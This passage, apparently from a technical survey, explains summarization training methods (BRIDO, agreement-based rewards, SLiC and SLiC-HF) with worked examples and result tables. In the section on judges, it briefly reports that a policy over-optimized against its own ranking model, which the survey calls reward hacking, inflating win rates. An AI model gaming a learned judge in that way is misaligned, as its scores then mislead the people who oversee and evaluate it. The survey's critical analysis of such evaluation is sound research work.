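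where $R$ is the ROUGE score between two summaries and $w$ is the weight of the reference. With $w = 0$, the reference plays no part in the ranking. With $w = 1$, it counts as one more candidate, and with $w = N-1$, it counts as much as all the other candidates together. As $w$ grows without limit, the ranking approaches BRIO's.

The rest of the training closely follows BRIO, including the maximum likelihood loss on the references. So BRIDO with $w = 0$ ignores the references when it ranks candidates but still learns from them. Lee and colleagues used 32 candidates instead of 16. In their best models, the margin was proportional to the difference in score instead of rank, so two candidates with nearly equal scores needed only a tiny gap in probability.

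They trained and tested on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The table shows G-Eval consistency and the QAFactEval score quoted above, which runs from 0 to 100. The last three rows differ only in $w$:

| Ranking used in training | XSum, G-Eval | XSum, QAFactEval | CNN/DailyMail, G-Eval | CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.62 | 20.29 | 4.42 | 80.56 |
| BRIO, original settings | 3.68 | 18.98 | 4.45 | 65.88 |
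| Reference only, BRIDO's settings | 3.77 | 20.15 | 4.52 | 70.25 |
| Other candidates only ($w = 0$) | 3.89 | 20.50 | 4.58 | 76.13 |
| Reference and other candidates equally ($w = 31$) | 3.91 | 20.27 | 4.62 | 70.61 |

Lee and colleagues report the last row as their best result, which improves on BRIO's G-Eval consistency by 6.25% on XSum and 3.82% on CNN/DailyMail. The third row is a fairer comparison because it uses BRIDO's settings but ranks by the reference alone. Those settings account for about two-fifths of the improvement on each dataset (0.09 of 0.23 points on XSum and 0.07 of 0.17 on CNN/DailyMail). The change of ranking accounts for the remaining 0.14 and 0.10 points, on a five-point scale.

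Differences that small are hard to interpret. Changing how strongly diverse beam search favored differences between candidates moved the score by up to 0.09 on XSum and 0.07 on CNN/DailyMail. The researchers ran no human evaluation, and they chose the final settings using the same GPT-4 ratings that they report, which probably inflates the winner's score.

The best weight for the reference also depends on the measure. On CNN/DailyMail, giving it half the weight produced the best G-Eval score but lost nearly all the improvement on QAFactEval. In the ferry example, the same weighting averages the two columns of the table and gives C a score of 0.62, B 0.45, D 0.41 and A 0.40. This puts the summary with the invented age back at the top and leaves the best summary last.

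Any gain in faithfulness from BRIDO comes with less overlap with the references than BRIO achieves. In its first tests, with no weight on the reference, BRIDO scored 45.81 ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 47.74 for BRIO and 44.24 for BART. The lower overlap matters little if the references are unreliable.

### Does agreement signal truth?

Lee and colleagues expected agreement to help because a fact has one correct version and many incorrect ones. If several models fill in a missing fact that they can work out from the context, most will give the correct answer, and the wrong answers will differ from one another. Even if the models all guess at random, no particular wrong answer should be more common than the right one.

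This argument assumes that errors are independent, but BRIDO's candidates for a given article all come from one model. If the model gives a 60% probability to the wrong date, the wrong date will usually win the vote, and drawing more candidates makes this more likely. Beam search makes the errors even less independent, because candidates in the same group often share their opening words. On XSum, BRIDO's 32 candidates came from four groups of eight, so one early mistake could get eight votes.

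Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model repeats the same error. They asked models trivia and science questions, took each model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more at random. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In two model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may be impossible to detect by checking whether their answers agree.

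They also tested a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from how the researchers selected the errors, so the trend with model size is more informative.

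A summarization model has the article in its input, unlike a model answering trivia from memory, so agreement should be more reliable for facts that the article states. But Maynez and colleagues found that models trained on XSum often add details that the article lacks. For those details, the model can use only what it learned in training, much as it would when answering trivia.

Lee and colleagues suggest taking candidates from several models, and some evidence supports this. Tan and colleagues found that a 70B model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one 14B model from another family made a self-consistent error.

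Different models can still share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a Claude model on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both were wrong on 15 of them, and they chose the same wrong option on 10, or 67%, compared with the 31% expected by chance. The sample is tiny, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong options. The 67% also covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't contradict the 9.6%. A mix of models should make shared errors less common, but it won't eliminate them.

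### Newer methods that train on agreement

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the output most similar to the others, is older than BRIDO. Researchers have mostly used it to select one finished output from many. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) explains that majority voting is a special case in which two answers count as similar only if they are identical. Summaries are almost never identical, so they need a measure of partial similarity, such as ROUGE. With $w = 0$, BRIDO's score is the same average similarity, but BRIDO uses it in training.

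*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) used average similarity as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of summaries, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Similarity was measured with BLEURT, a model trained to judge how close two texts are in meaning. After training on 5,000 XSum articles, an 8B Llama model's ROUGE-L rose from 0.362 to 0.410. Selecting the most typical of the original model's outputs gave 0.365, and training on random rewards lowered the score to 0.329, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone. A 7B Mistral model improved only from 0.231 to 0.247, no more than it gained from selection, and the two smallest models tested got worse.

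Training saves computation later because the policy needs to write only one summary per article. The researchers estimate that these savings exceed the computation used for training after about 1,300 articles. They warn that if a model's candidates are poor or too similar, the method may train the policy to reproduce those flaws.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, used agreement among outputs to build preference pairs for DPO. They sampled 64 outputs for each input and converted each into a vector representing its meaning. They discarded outliers by clustering, then paired the output most similar to the rest with the one least similar. On CNN/DailyMail, a 7B Qwen model's BLEURT score against the references rose from 33.9 to 42.6, but an 8B Llama model's barely moved, from 45.48 to 45.53. Qwen's larger gain may partly reflect formatting, since Qwen sometimes reasoned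 for so long that it ran out of room before giving the summary.

To check that agreement carried information, Jiang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected outputs in every pair. Training then made nearly all the models worse than before. But the information was weak. In translation, where they could compare agreement with a trained quality metric, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.24. They didn't run this test for summaries. Their summarization scores, like those of Ichihara and colleagues, measure similarity to references, so neither experiment shows whether agreement makes summaries more faithful.

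The best evidence on factual accuracy comes from question answering. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) compared individual statements instead of whole texts. They sampled 30 long answers to each question, split them into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. An answer gained a point for each sentence grouped with at least one other and lost a point for each sentence that stood alone. They then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair for DPO.

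They then checked the trained models' claims against Wikipedia. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 41.7% to 51.8% for Phi-3, which has about 4 billion parameters, and from 55.9% to 58.0% for an 8B Llama model. Both results were better than those of a method trained on outside fact checks. But Phi-3 made about a quarter fewer claims per biography, 67 instead of 88. Its sampled answers agreed with each other less often, so shorter answers tended to score higher because they had fewer sentences that could lose points.

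The same scoring would have trouble with the ferry summaries, even if it split them into separate facts. Candidate A gains points for the Monday stop and the repairs, which other candidates also mention, but loses as many for the free bus and the Friday return, which are true but which no other candidate mentions. Its total is zero. Candidate D also scores zero, because it gains a point for Monday and loses one for claiming that the ferry will close for good.

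## SLiC, a separate calibration stage after fine-tuning

About six months after BRIO appeared, Zhao and colleagues at Google proposed sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Like BRIO, it trains a model on candidates ranked by their similarity to the reference, but it measures similarity using the model's internal representations instead of ROUGE. The researchers also replaced each part of the method in turn, and their results suggest which parts matter.

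### The algorithm

SLiC adds a third stage to the usual pretraining and fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on documents and their references.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write several candidates for every document in the training set. The experiments used 15.
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference.
4. Continue training the fine-tuned model on the loss

$$L(\theta) = \sum L^{\text{cal}} + \lambda L^{\text{reg}}$$

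The calibration loss $L^{\text{cal}}$ trains the model to rank candidates correctly. The regularization loss $L^{\text{reg}}$, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model close to its fine-tuned state.

The model generates its candidates only once, before step 4. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which has to generate new summaries throughout training. But the candidates become off-policy as training continues, because they reflect what the fine-tuned model would generate rather than what the current model would.

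### Similarity in the model's hidden states

As the model processes a summary, it produces a vector for each token, called a hidden state, which depends on the document and on the summary so far. SLiC compares the hidden states of a candidate $\hat{y}$ with those of the reference $\bar{y}$. For each span of $n$ tokens in the candidate, it finds the most similar span in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision $P_n$. Starting from the reference's spans instead gives the recall $R_n$:

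$$P_n = \frac{1}{|\hat{e}|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \hat{e}_{i:i+n}^{\top}\bar{e}_{j:j+n} \qquad R_n = \frac{1}{|\bar{e}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \hat{e}_{i:i+n}^{\top}\bar{e}_{j:j+n}$$

$$s(\hat{y}, \bar{y}; x) = \sum_{n \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ and $\bar{e}$ are the two sets of hidden states and $x$ is the document. Adding material that is not in the reference lowers a candidate's precision, and omitting part of the reference lowers its recall. The formula extends BERTScore, which uses a separate model, compares only single tokens and ignores the document.

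Zhao and colleagues ranked summaries using hidden states instead of ROUGE because they also evaluated their models with ROUGE, and over-optimizing for it could have inflated the scores. Using hidden states also requires no extra model.

The comparison of ranking methods used a PEGASUS model with 500 million parameters and four datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, RedditTIFU (Reddit stories summarized by their authors) and SAMSum (chat conversations summarized by linguists). Scores were the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L for each dataset, averaged across datasets. Ranking by hidden states raised this average by 3.20% over the fine-tuned model, and ranking by ROUGE raised it by 3.26%, so training on the test metric gave almost no advantage over using hidden states. Ranking by token embeddings, which represent a token by the same vector in every context, raised the average by only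 1.64%.

SLiC compares hidden states, but it still ranks candidates by their similarity to the reference. In the ferry example, candidate C would probably still rank first because it differs from the reference by only two words.

### Four calibration losses

The researchers tested four losses to answer two questions: whether it matters how much better one candidate is than another, and whether comparing a whole list works better than comparing pairs. In the formulas below, $\hat{y}_+$ is the better candidate in a pair, $\hat{y}_-$ is the worse one, and $s$ is similarity to the reference:

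$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; \beta - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_- \mid x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \beta(s_+ - s_-) - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_- \mid x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{list rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \beta|i-j| - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_i s_i\, \frac{P_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x)}{\sum_k P_\theta(\hat{y}_k \mid x)}$$

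The rank loss uses randomly drawn pairs and requires the same lead, $\beta$, in every pair, while the margin loss requires a larger lead when the difference in similarity is larger. The list rank loss is BRIO's contrastive loss without the length adjustment. The expected reward loss has no margin and maximizes the average similarity of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities as if they were the only possible outputs.

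Suppose a model has written four candidates:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Log probability | −12 | −10 | −11 | −14 |

A is the best candidate but only the third most probable. With $\beta = 1$, the rank loss requires A's log probability to be at least 1 higher than B's. It is 2 lower, so the loss for that pair is 3. A's log probability is 2 higher than D's, so the loss for that pair is 0.

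The list rank loss requires A to lead B by 1, C by 2 and D by 3. Three pairs fall short of their margins, by 3, 3 and 1, so the loss is 7. The expected reward loss weights each candidate's similarity by its share of the probability, and these shares are about 9%, 66%, 24% and 1%. The weighted average is 0.48, so the loss is −0.48.

Each loss changes the probabilities in a different way. For the margin loss, the table uses $\beta = 10$, which means A must lead B by 1 and D by 4:

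| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, over all pairs | up | down | down | no change |
| Margin | up | down | down | down |
| List rank | up | down | down | down |
| Expected reward | up | up | down | down |

The first three losses lower the probability of B, the second-best candidate, because B is more probable than A. The expected reward loss raises B's probability because B's similarity is slightly above the average of 0.48, and it raises B's log probability slightly more strongly than A's. The strength of this effect is a candidate's share of the probability multiplied by the distance of its similarity from the average, which is 0.012 for B and 0.011 for A. This loss can therefore reinforce a decent candidate that is already probable more than a better but less probable one.

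The final models used the rank loss with a margin of $\beta = 10$, so the better candidate in each pair had to be about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one. Every pair in the example would fall short of this margin, and the combined effect would be to raise the probabilities of A and B and lower those of C and D.

Once a pair meets its margin, its rank loss is zero, so training concentrates on the pairs that fall short, as *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that DPO has the same general form but a smooth loss, which never quite reaches zero. TRL, a library for training language models, offers the SLiC-style loss as a preference-training option, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). TRL's version compares the model's probabilities with those of a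 frozen earlier model.

All four losses improved on fine-tuning alone. The rank loss gained 4.27%, the margin loss 3.63%, list rank 3.49% and expected reward 3.47%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences between them.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. On RedditTIFU, the rank loss had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four losses. The expected reward loss gained 3.20%, 3.70% and 3.96% in other comparisons in the paper, where the listed settings are the same except for the choice of learning rate. Those gains differ by up to 0.76 points, almost as much as the 0.80-point gap between the best and worst losses. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), an earlier comparison of losses for whole sequences, found that they performed similarly.

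### Regularization, candidates and starting point

The researchers tried two regularization losses, both computed on the reference. One, cross entropy, is the ordinary maximum likelihood loss, which BRIO also uses. The other, a KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving away from the fine-tuned model, $P_{\theta_{ft}}$:

$$L_{\text{kl}} = \sum_t P_\theta(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x) \log \frac{P_\theta(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x)}{P_{\theta_{ft}}(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x)}$$

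With the rank loss, cross entropy led to a gain of 4.06% and the KL penalty to 4.09%.

Without regularization, the gain was 3.48%, or about 85% of the best gain. This is surprising, because BRIO's contrastive loss on its own left a model unable to write summaries. SLiC's rank loss has the same weakness in principle, but training may have ended before the model drifted far from the fine-tuned model.

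The decoding method used for the candidates made little difference. Beam search gave a gain of 3.70%, nucleus sampling 3.51% and diverse beam search 3.26%. Systems that only select among finished candidates usually benefit from more variety, and experiments on long scientific documents have shown that candidate sets with wider gaps in quality can also help calibration.

The choice of which saved model from fine-tuning to calibrate mattered more. Starting from the one with the best ROUGE on validation data led to a gain of 3.96%, compared with 4.93% for the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one that best predicted the reference tokens. The final recipe used the lowest-perplexity model with beam search, the rank loss and the KL regularizer.

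### Decoding without corrections

Developers usually correct for known flaws in a model's probabilities when it generates text. For example, length normalization adjusts for length, as in BRIO's scores, and repetition blocking prevents the model from repeating a sequence of words.

The fine-tuned model depended heavily on length normalization. Without it, the model's average score fell by 5.15%, and its ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail dropped from 44.74 to 39.37. For the calibrated model, normalization only increased the gain over the fine-tuned model from 3.31% to 3.42%. A likely reason is that SLiC's losses compare total log probabilities, so when a long candidate is better than a short one, the model must learn to give it a higher total despite the extra tokens.

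Calibration also reduced repetition. On RedditTIFU, length normalization more than tripled the fine-tuned model's repetition rate. The calibrated model without length normalization produced about a thirtieth as many summaries with repetition as the fine-tuned model with it, and repetition was less common in its summaries than in the references.

The calibrated model's scores also held up better with wide beams. On RedditTIFU, widening the beam from 1 to 20 lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 from 27.78 to 24.10, while the calibrated model's stayed at about 30. In the full results, most of the calibrated model's gain from a wider beam comes by a width of about 5, and some scores then fall slightly, although the researchers describe steady improvement as the beam grows.

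The underlying problem persists in newer models. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that very improbable answers were usually wrong, but above a certain point, higher probability did not reliably indicate a correct answer. It recommends using probability to filter out bad answers rather than to pick the best one.

### Model size and final scores

Calibration showed no sign of becoming less useful as models grew from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, as it might if it only corrected a weakness of small models. Zhao and colleagues tested four sizes using the expected reward loss. With a beam of 5, their results work out to average gains of 4.4% at 50 million parameters, 3.0% at 200 million, 3.1% at 500 million and 3.9% at 2 billion. However, even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

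Calibration sometimes let a small model outscore a much larger one. On CNN/DailyMail, the calibrated 200-million-parameter model scored 46.18 ROUGE-1, compared with 45.40 for the fine-tuned model ten times its size. On XSum, the larger model scored higher, with 48.94 compared with 46.04. Model size made much less difference on CNN/DailyMail, so calibration had a smaller gap to close there.

For the final tests, the researchers pretrained the 2-billion-parameter model for longer and applied the full recipe. The table shows ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 on the summarization test sets:

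| Dataset | Fine-tuned | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.31 / 21.91 | 47.97 / 24.18 |
| XSum | 49.57 / 26.77 | 49.77 / 27.09 |
| RedditTIFU | 28.73 / 10.12 | 32.03 / 11.13 |
| SAMSum | 53.64 / 29.21 | 54.37 / 29.88 |

Calibration raised ROUGE-1 by more than 3 points on two of the datasets and by less than 1 point on the others. It also improved scores on four tasks other than summarization, including writing questions and describing structured data. On XSum, the calibrated model matched the ROUGE-2 score of a model with 268 billion parameters.

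SLiC's CNN/DailyMail score is only slightly above BRIO's 47.78, and BRIO used a model about a sixth of the size, so the final scores don't show that SLiC is a better training method.

### What ROUGE cannot settle

The researchers didn't ask people to judge the summaries. Their results show that calibration brings a model's output closer to the references as measured by ROUGE, which the model wasn't directly trained on, but they don't show that readers prefer the result. Higher ROUGE scores may not reflect readers' preferences, since in OpenAI's Reddit experiment ROUGE agreed with labelers no better than chance on pairs of summaries from the best policy.

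SLiC's ranking also depends on good references, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge are not always available. In a 2023 follow-up, *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues, including several of the SLiC researchers, pointed out that a summary can move closer to the reference without becoming more faithful to the document. They kept the rank loss but ranked candidates by whether the document supported them.

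Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) applied a related method to translation in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences and scored the translations with an automatic quality metric. They then trained translation models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to assign these translations log probabilities that correlate with the scores. Bilingual speakers rated 200 pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, each with one translation from a calibrated 7B model and one from an existing model of the same size. The calibrated model's translation scored higher in 106 pairs, lower in 32 and the same in 62.

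Unlike the rank loss, a correlation depends on how far apart the quality scores are. Wu and colleagues' method did better than a preference method that used only the best and worst translation of each sentence, and it kept improving with more samples after the other method had leveled off at about eight. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the size of the score differences matters.

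Wu and colleagues also compared three metrics for scoring the training translations. The one that used a reference translation led to the smallest gains on all three test metrics, including itself. They suggest that it undervalues good translations that don't resemble the reference. Summaries can vary even more than translations, so the same problem could limit SLiC. *SLiC-HF* (2023) avoids this problem by ranking candidates with human preferences instead of references.

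## SLiC-HF, which replaces the reference with human preference

SLiC-HF ("HF" for "human feedback") could reuse SLiC's training stage, which requires only a judgment of which of two candidates is better. Its researchers, most of whom had worked on SLiC, used the comparisons that OpenAI had released from its Reddit experiment instead of collecting their own. *SLiC-HF* therefore also tests whether judgments of some models' summaries can improve a different model.

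For a post $x$ with a better summary $y^+$ and a worse summary $y^-$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is SLiC's rank loss. The margin $\delta$ is 1, so the better summary has to be about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one, a much weaker requirement than the 22,000 times in SLiC. The second term is the cross entropy regularizer, which keeps the probability of a target summary $y_{\text{ref}}$ high. Despite the notation, this target doesn't have to be a human-written reference. The researchers preferred this regularizer to a KL penalty because it doesn't require a second copy of the model.

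SLiC-HF tests two sources of pairs of summaries. In the "sample-rank" version, the fine-tuned model writes 8 candidates for each training post, and a model trained on the human comparisons ranks them. The "direct" version trains on the pairs that OpenAI's labelers judged, most of which contain summaries from OpenAI's models.

### Reward model or ranking model

For sample-rank, SLiC-HF trains two models to stand in for the labelers, both starting from T5-XXL, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters. The reward model takes a post with one summary. It is trained to output "Good" if the labeler preferred that summary and "Bad" otherwise, and the probability of "Good" is the summary's score. The ranking model takes a post with two summaries and outputs "A" or "B" to indicate the better one. Its training data includes each pair in both orders so that it doesn't learn to favor one position.

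On comparisons held out from training, the ranking model matched the labelers' choice 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%. That gap is about as large as the gain from doubling a reward model's size, which Stiennon and colleagues put at 1.8 points. (Doubling the number of comparisons gained them 1.1 points.)

SLiC-HF attributes the gap to converting pairwise judgments into scores for single summaries, which adds noise. The way the reward model was trained may have made this worse, because a mediocre summary counts as "Good" if it beat a terrible one, and the same summary can be "Good" in one comparison and "Bad" in another. OpenAI's reward model loss doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the difference between two scores.

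### A four-candidate tournament

The ranking model compares two summaries at a time rather than scoring each one, so the researchers ranked candidates with a single-elimination tournament. In the ferry example, A is accurate and complete, B is accurate but incomplete, C exaggerates the length of the closure, and D says the closure is permanent. Suppose the first round pairs A with B and C with D. If the ranking model chooses as most readers probably would, A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final.

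Each match becomes a training pair. With invented log probabilities, the rank loss for each is:

| Match | Winner | Winner's log probability | Loser's log probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | −20 | −15 | 6 |
| C against D | C | −18 | −16 | 3 |
| A against C | A | −20 | −18 | 3 |

Two pairs raise A's probability, one lowers B's, and one lowers D's. C wins once and loses once, so the two effects on its probability cancel. Most readers would prefer B to C, but the tournament never compares them, and of the two, only B becomes less likely.

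In exchange, tournaments require fewer comparisons. Ranking 8 candidates takes 7 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. With 64 candidates, a tournament takes 63 comparisons instead of 2,016.

Later studies disagree about how much unlucky pairings matter. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tournaments to train models on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. With random pairings, strong outputs eliminated each other early, which made the ranking less accurate. Comparing each output with a single baseline output first, then matching the strongest with the weakest, was nearly as accurate as comparing every pair. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead reshuffled the pairings, repeated the tournament and added up the wins. But *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which used tournaments only to choose a final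 answer, found that eliminating a strong candidate early was rarely a problem.

SLiC-HF is less affected by an unlucky draw than methods that turn a candidate's finishing position into a reward. The draw can leave out a useful comparison, as with B and C, but it doesn't make any of the labels wrong.

A tournament also affects which summaries the model trains on most. With 8 candidates, the winner appears in three of the seven pairs, and half the candidates appear only once. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2023), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested whether the later rounds help by comparing training on the four first-round pairs with training on all seven, using the same Reddit task and DPO's loss. The later rounds raised the win rate against references from 88.63% to 90.69% when judged by the ranking model that labeled the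 pairs, but only from 68.51% to 68.57% when judged by PaLM 2-L, a large language model not used in training. With 8 candidates, then, the later rounds may mostly have fitted the policy to the ranking model's preferences.

### Why direct training kept lengthening summaries

The direct version skips sampling and ranking, so it is almost as simple as ordinary fine-tuning. But although its calibration loss fell as expected, its summaries kept getting longer throughout training, whereas sample-rank converged reliably.

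The researchers suspect that the problem came from where the pairs were sourced. The T5 model being trained would be unlikely to write many of the summaries that OpenAI's labelers compared. Training can lower the loss by changing the probabilities of those summaries, and side effects on the model's own summaries can go uncorrected because the pairs include none of them. In sample-rank, the fine-tuned model writes both summaries in every pair, so the loss acts on text that the model was likely to produce, at least at the start of training.

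The labelers' preference for longer summaries is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the ranking model learned from the same judgments and sample-rank still produced summaries of about 38 words. The researchers didn't test other explanations, such as the possibility that preferred and rejected summaries differ more in length when they come from different systems than when one model wrote both.

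To get a usable result from direct training, the researchers chose the saved version of the model with the highest win rate according to the ranking model, so in practice the direct version also needed the ranking model to decide when to stop. The chosen model's summaries averaged 41 words.

### What the losing summaries add

The researchers compared both versions with simpler ways of using the same data. The model that wrote the summaries was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. The win rates are against the references, which averaged 27 words, and the ranking model was the judge:

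| Training | Words per summary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references only | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on summaries that labelers preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of 8 own samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| Direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| Sample-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| Sample-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

Further fine-tuning on the best of 8 samples uses the same ranking model as the last row but discards the losing candidates. It achieved about half of sample-rank's improvement over the original fine-tuned model. Similarly, training only on the summaries that labelers preferred achieved less than a fifth of the improvement from training directly on complete pairs. Most of the benefit of the human data therefore depended on showing the model the worse summary alongside the better one.

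In both cases, training on pairs also produced summaries about 10 words longer than training on the winners alone did, and these win rates don't separate the effect of length from the effect of better content.

Win rates were much higher with a larger summarization model. The fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters had a win rate of 62.34%, and sample-rank raised it to 96.10%. Drawing 64 candidates per post instead of 8 raised the smaller model's win rate only from 86.21% to 86.41%.

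The judge may have underestimated the benefit of more candidates. When Liu and colleagues made the same change with DPO's loss and a full tournament, their ranking model's figure also barely rose (90.69% to 91.14%), but PaLM 2-L's rose from 68.57% to 71.08%. Because the loss was different, this doesn't overturn the SLiC-HF result, but it is a reason not to assume that 8 candidates are enough.

### Training without references

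The 86.21% result still used references as the regularizer's target, $y_{\text{ref}}$. When the researchers used the tournament winner as the target instead, which removed references from the loss, the win rate was 85.51%. When the reward model ranked the candidates, the top-ranked candidate was a slightly better target than the reference, with a win rate of 83.52% compared with 82.42%.

So neither target has a consistent advantage, and this stage of training doesn't need references. A developer with a fine-tuned model and a ranking model could continue training on posts that nobody has summarized. BRIO, BRIDO and the original SLiC all used references at this stage.

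SLiC-HF still used references in earlier stages. The fine-tuned model learned to summarize from about 117,000 of them, and many of the human comparisons used to train the ranking model included a reference as one of the two summaries.

Later tests suggest that the choice of target makes little difference because the regularizer has little effect. Liu and colleagues trained SLiC models with regularization weights from 0 to 500. Win rates stayed between 90.06% and 90.83% when judged by the ranking model, and between 67.34% and 67.84% when judged by PaLM 2-L. The model trained with a weight of 0 used neither the reference nor its own best candidate as a target, and its summaries were about as good as the others.

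### Judges that did not label the training data

The ranking model used to compute all the win rates in the SLiC-HF table also labeled the training pairs for the best results. If it wrongly favors some kind of summary, training on its labels produces more summaries of that kind, and the same error then raises their win rates. Using the same model for both also gives sample-rank with the ranking model an unfair advantage over sample-rank with the reward model.

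Liu and colleagues measured the size of this problem by adding two judges. They trained a model almost identical to SLiC-HF's sample-rank version, but without the regularizer or the tournament. Its summaries beat the references 90.15% of the time according to the ranking model, 80.19% according to a separate reward model based on PaLM 2-S, and 67.34% according to PaLM 2-L. The PaLM 2-S model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ranking model, so the two could share some errors. PaLM 2-L was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. It could also return a tie, which may explain part of its lower figure.

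All three judges still preferred the trained model to the references, so the improvement is real, but the first figure exaggerates it. The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between methods. On the same kind of pairs, DPO's loss had a win rate of 88.63% according to the ranking model, lower than SLiC's, and 69.02% according to PaLM 2-L, higher than SLiC's. The differences are under two points, but Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern as reward hacking, or over-optimization, by SLiC's loss.

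Later work still uses one model to judge outputs in both training and evaluation. In the main results of Yang and colleagues, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model decides the tournaments during training and grades the finished reports, although they say the gains remained with other judges.

### Human evaluations

In SLiC-HF, crowd workers also compared four summaries of each of 100 posts, with three raters per post. The SLiC-HF model tested was the one regularized on its own best candidates. Raters chose its summary 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the two fine-tuned models' summaries 5% each. They had no preference in the remaining 4%.

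With a sample of 100 posts, the 73% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is small compared with the 60-point lead. But choosing the best of four summaries does not show how much better it was. Average quality ratings were closer, at 3.82 out of 5 for SLiC-HF and 3.17 for the references. SLiC-HF also had higher ratings than the fine-tuned models among summaries of similar relative length, so length does not explain all of the improvement.

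The test provides little evidence about faithfulness. Raters marked 96.56% of SLiC-HF's summaries as factual, compared with 94.16% of the references. Each system received about 300 judgments, so the difference is about seven judgments.

To compare SLiC-HF with RLHF, the researchers used the summaries that OpenAI had published from its 6.7B policy, which they describe as a 6B model. They first checked that the two projects had similar starting points:

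| Google's model | OpenAI's model | Google's win rate | Average words (Google, OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 56% | 23.7, 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF with the reward model | RLHF | 56% | 38.4, 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF with the ranking model | RLHF | 66% | 36.9, 33.0 |

Only the 66% result is statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer than the RLHF policy's, and among summaries of similar length the two were about equally good. With the reward model, SLiC-HF won by the same margin as the fine-tuned model had before any preference training, so this comparison is no evidence that calibration improves summaries more than PPO does.

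Matching PPO is still impressive for a model with about a ninth as many parameters. However, SLiC-HF trained this smaller summarizer using an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which was larger than OpenAI's reward model. The two projects also started from different pretrained models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the training method.

### Memory and decoding costs compared with PPO

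The stronger case for SLiC-HF is that it is simpler and needs fewer computing resources. PPO uses four models during training: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model for the KL penalty, and a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished summary. Stiennon and colleagues made all four the same size and gave the value model its own parameters, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. With 6.7B models, PPO therefore keeps about 27 billion parameters in memory.

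SLiC-HF needs only the summarization model in memory during training, because the ranking model runs beforehand. Its model weights therefore take up a quarter of the memory that PPO's do. SLiC-HF also updates only one model at each step, while PPO updates both the policy and the value model.

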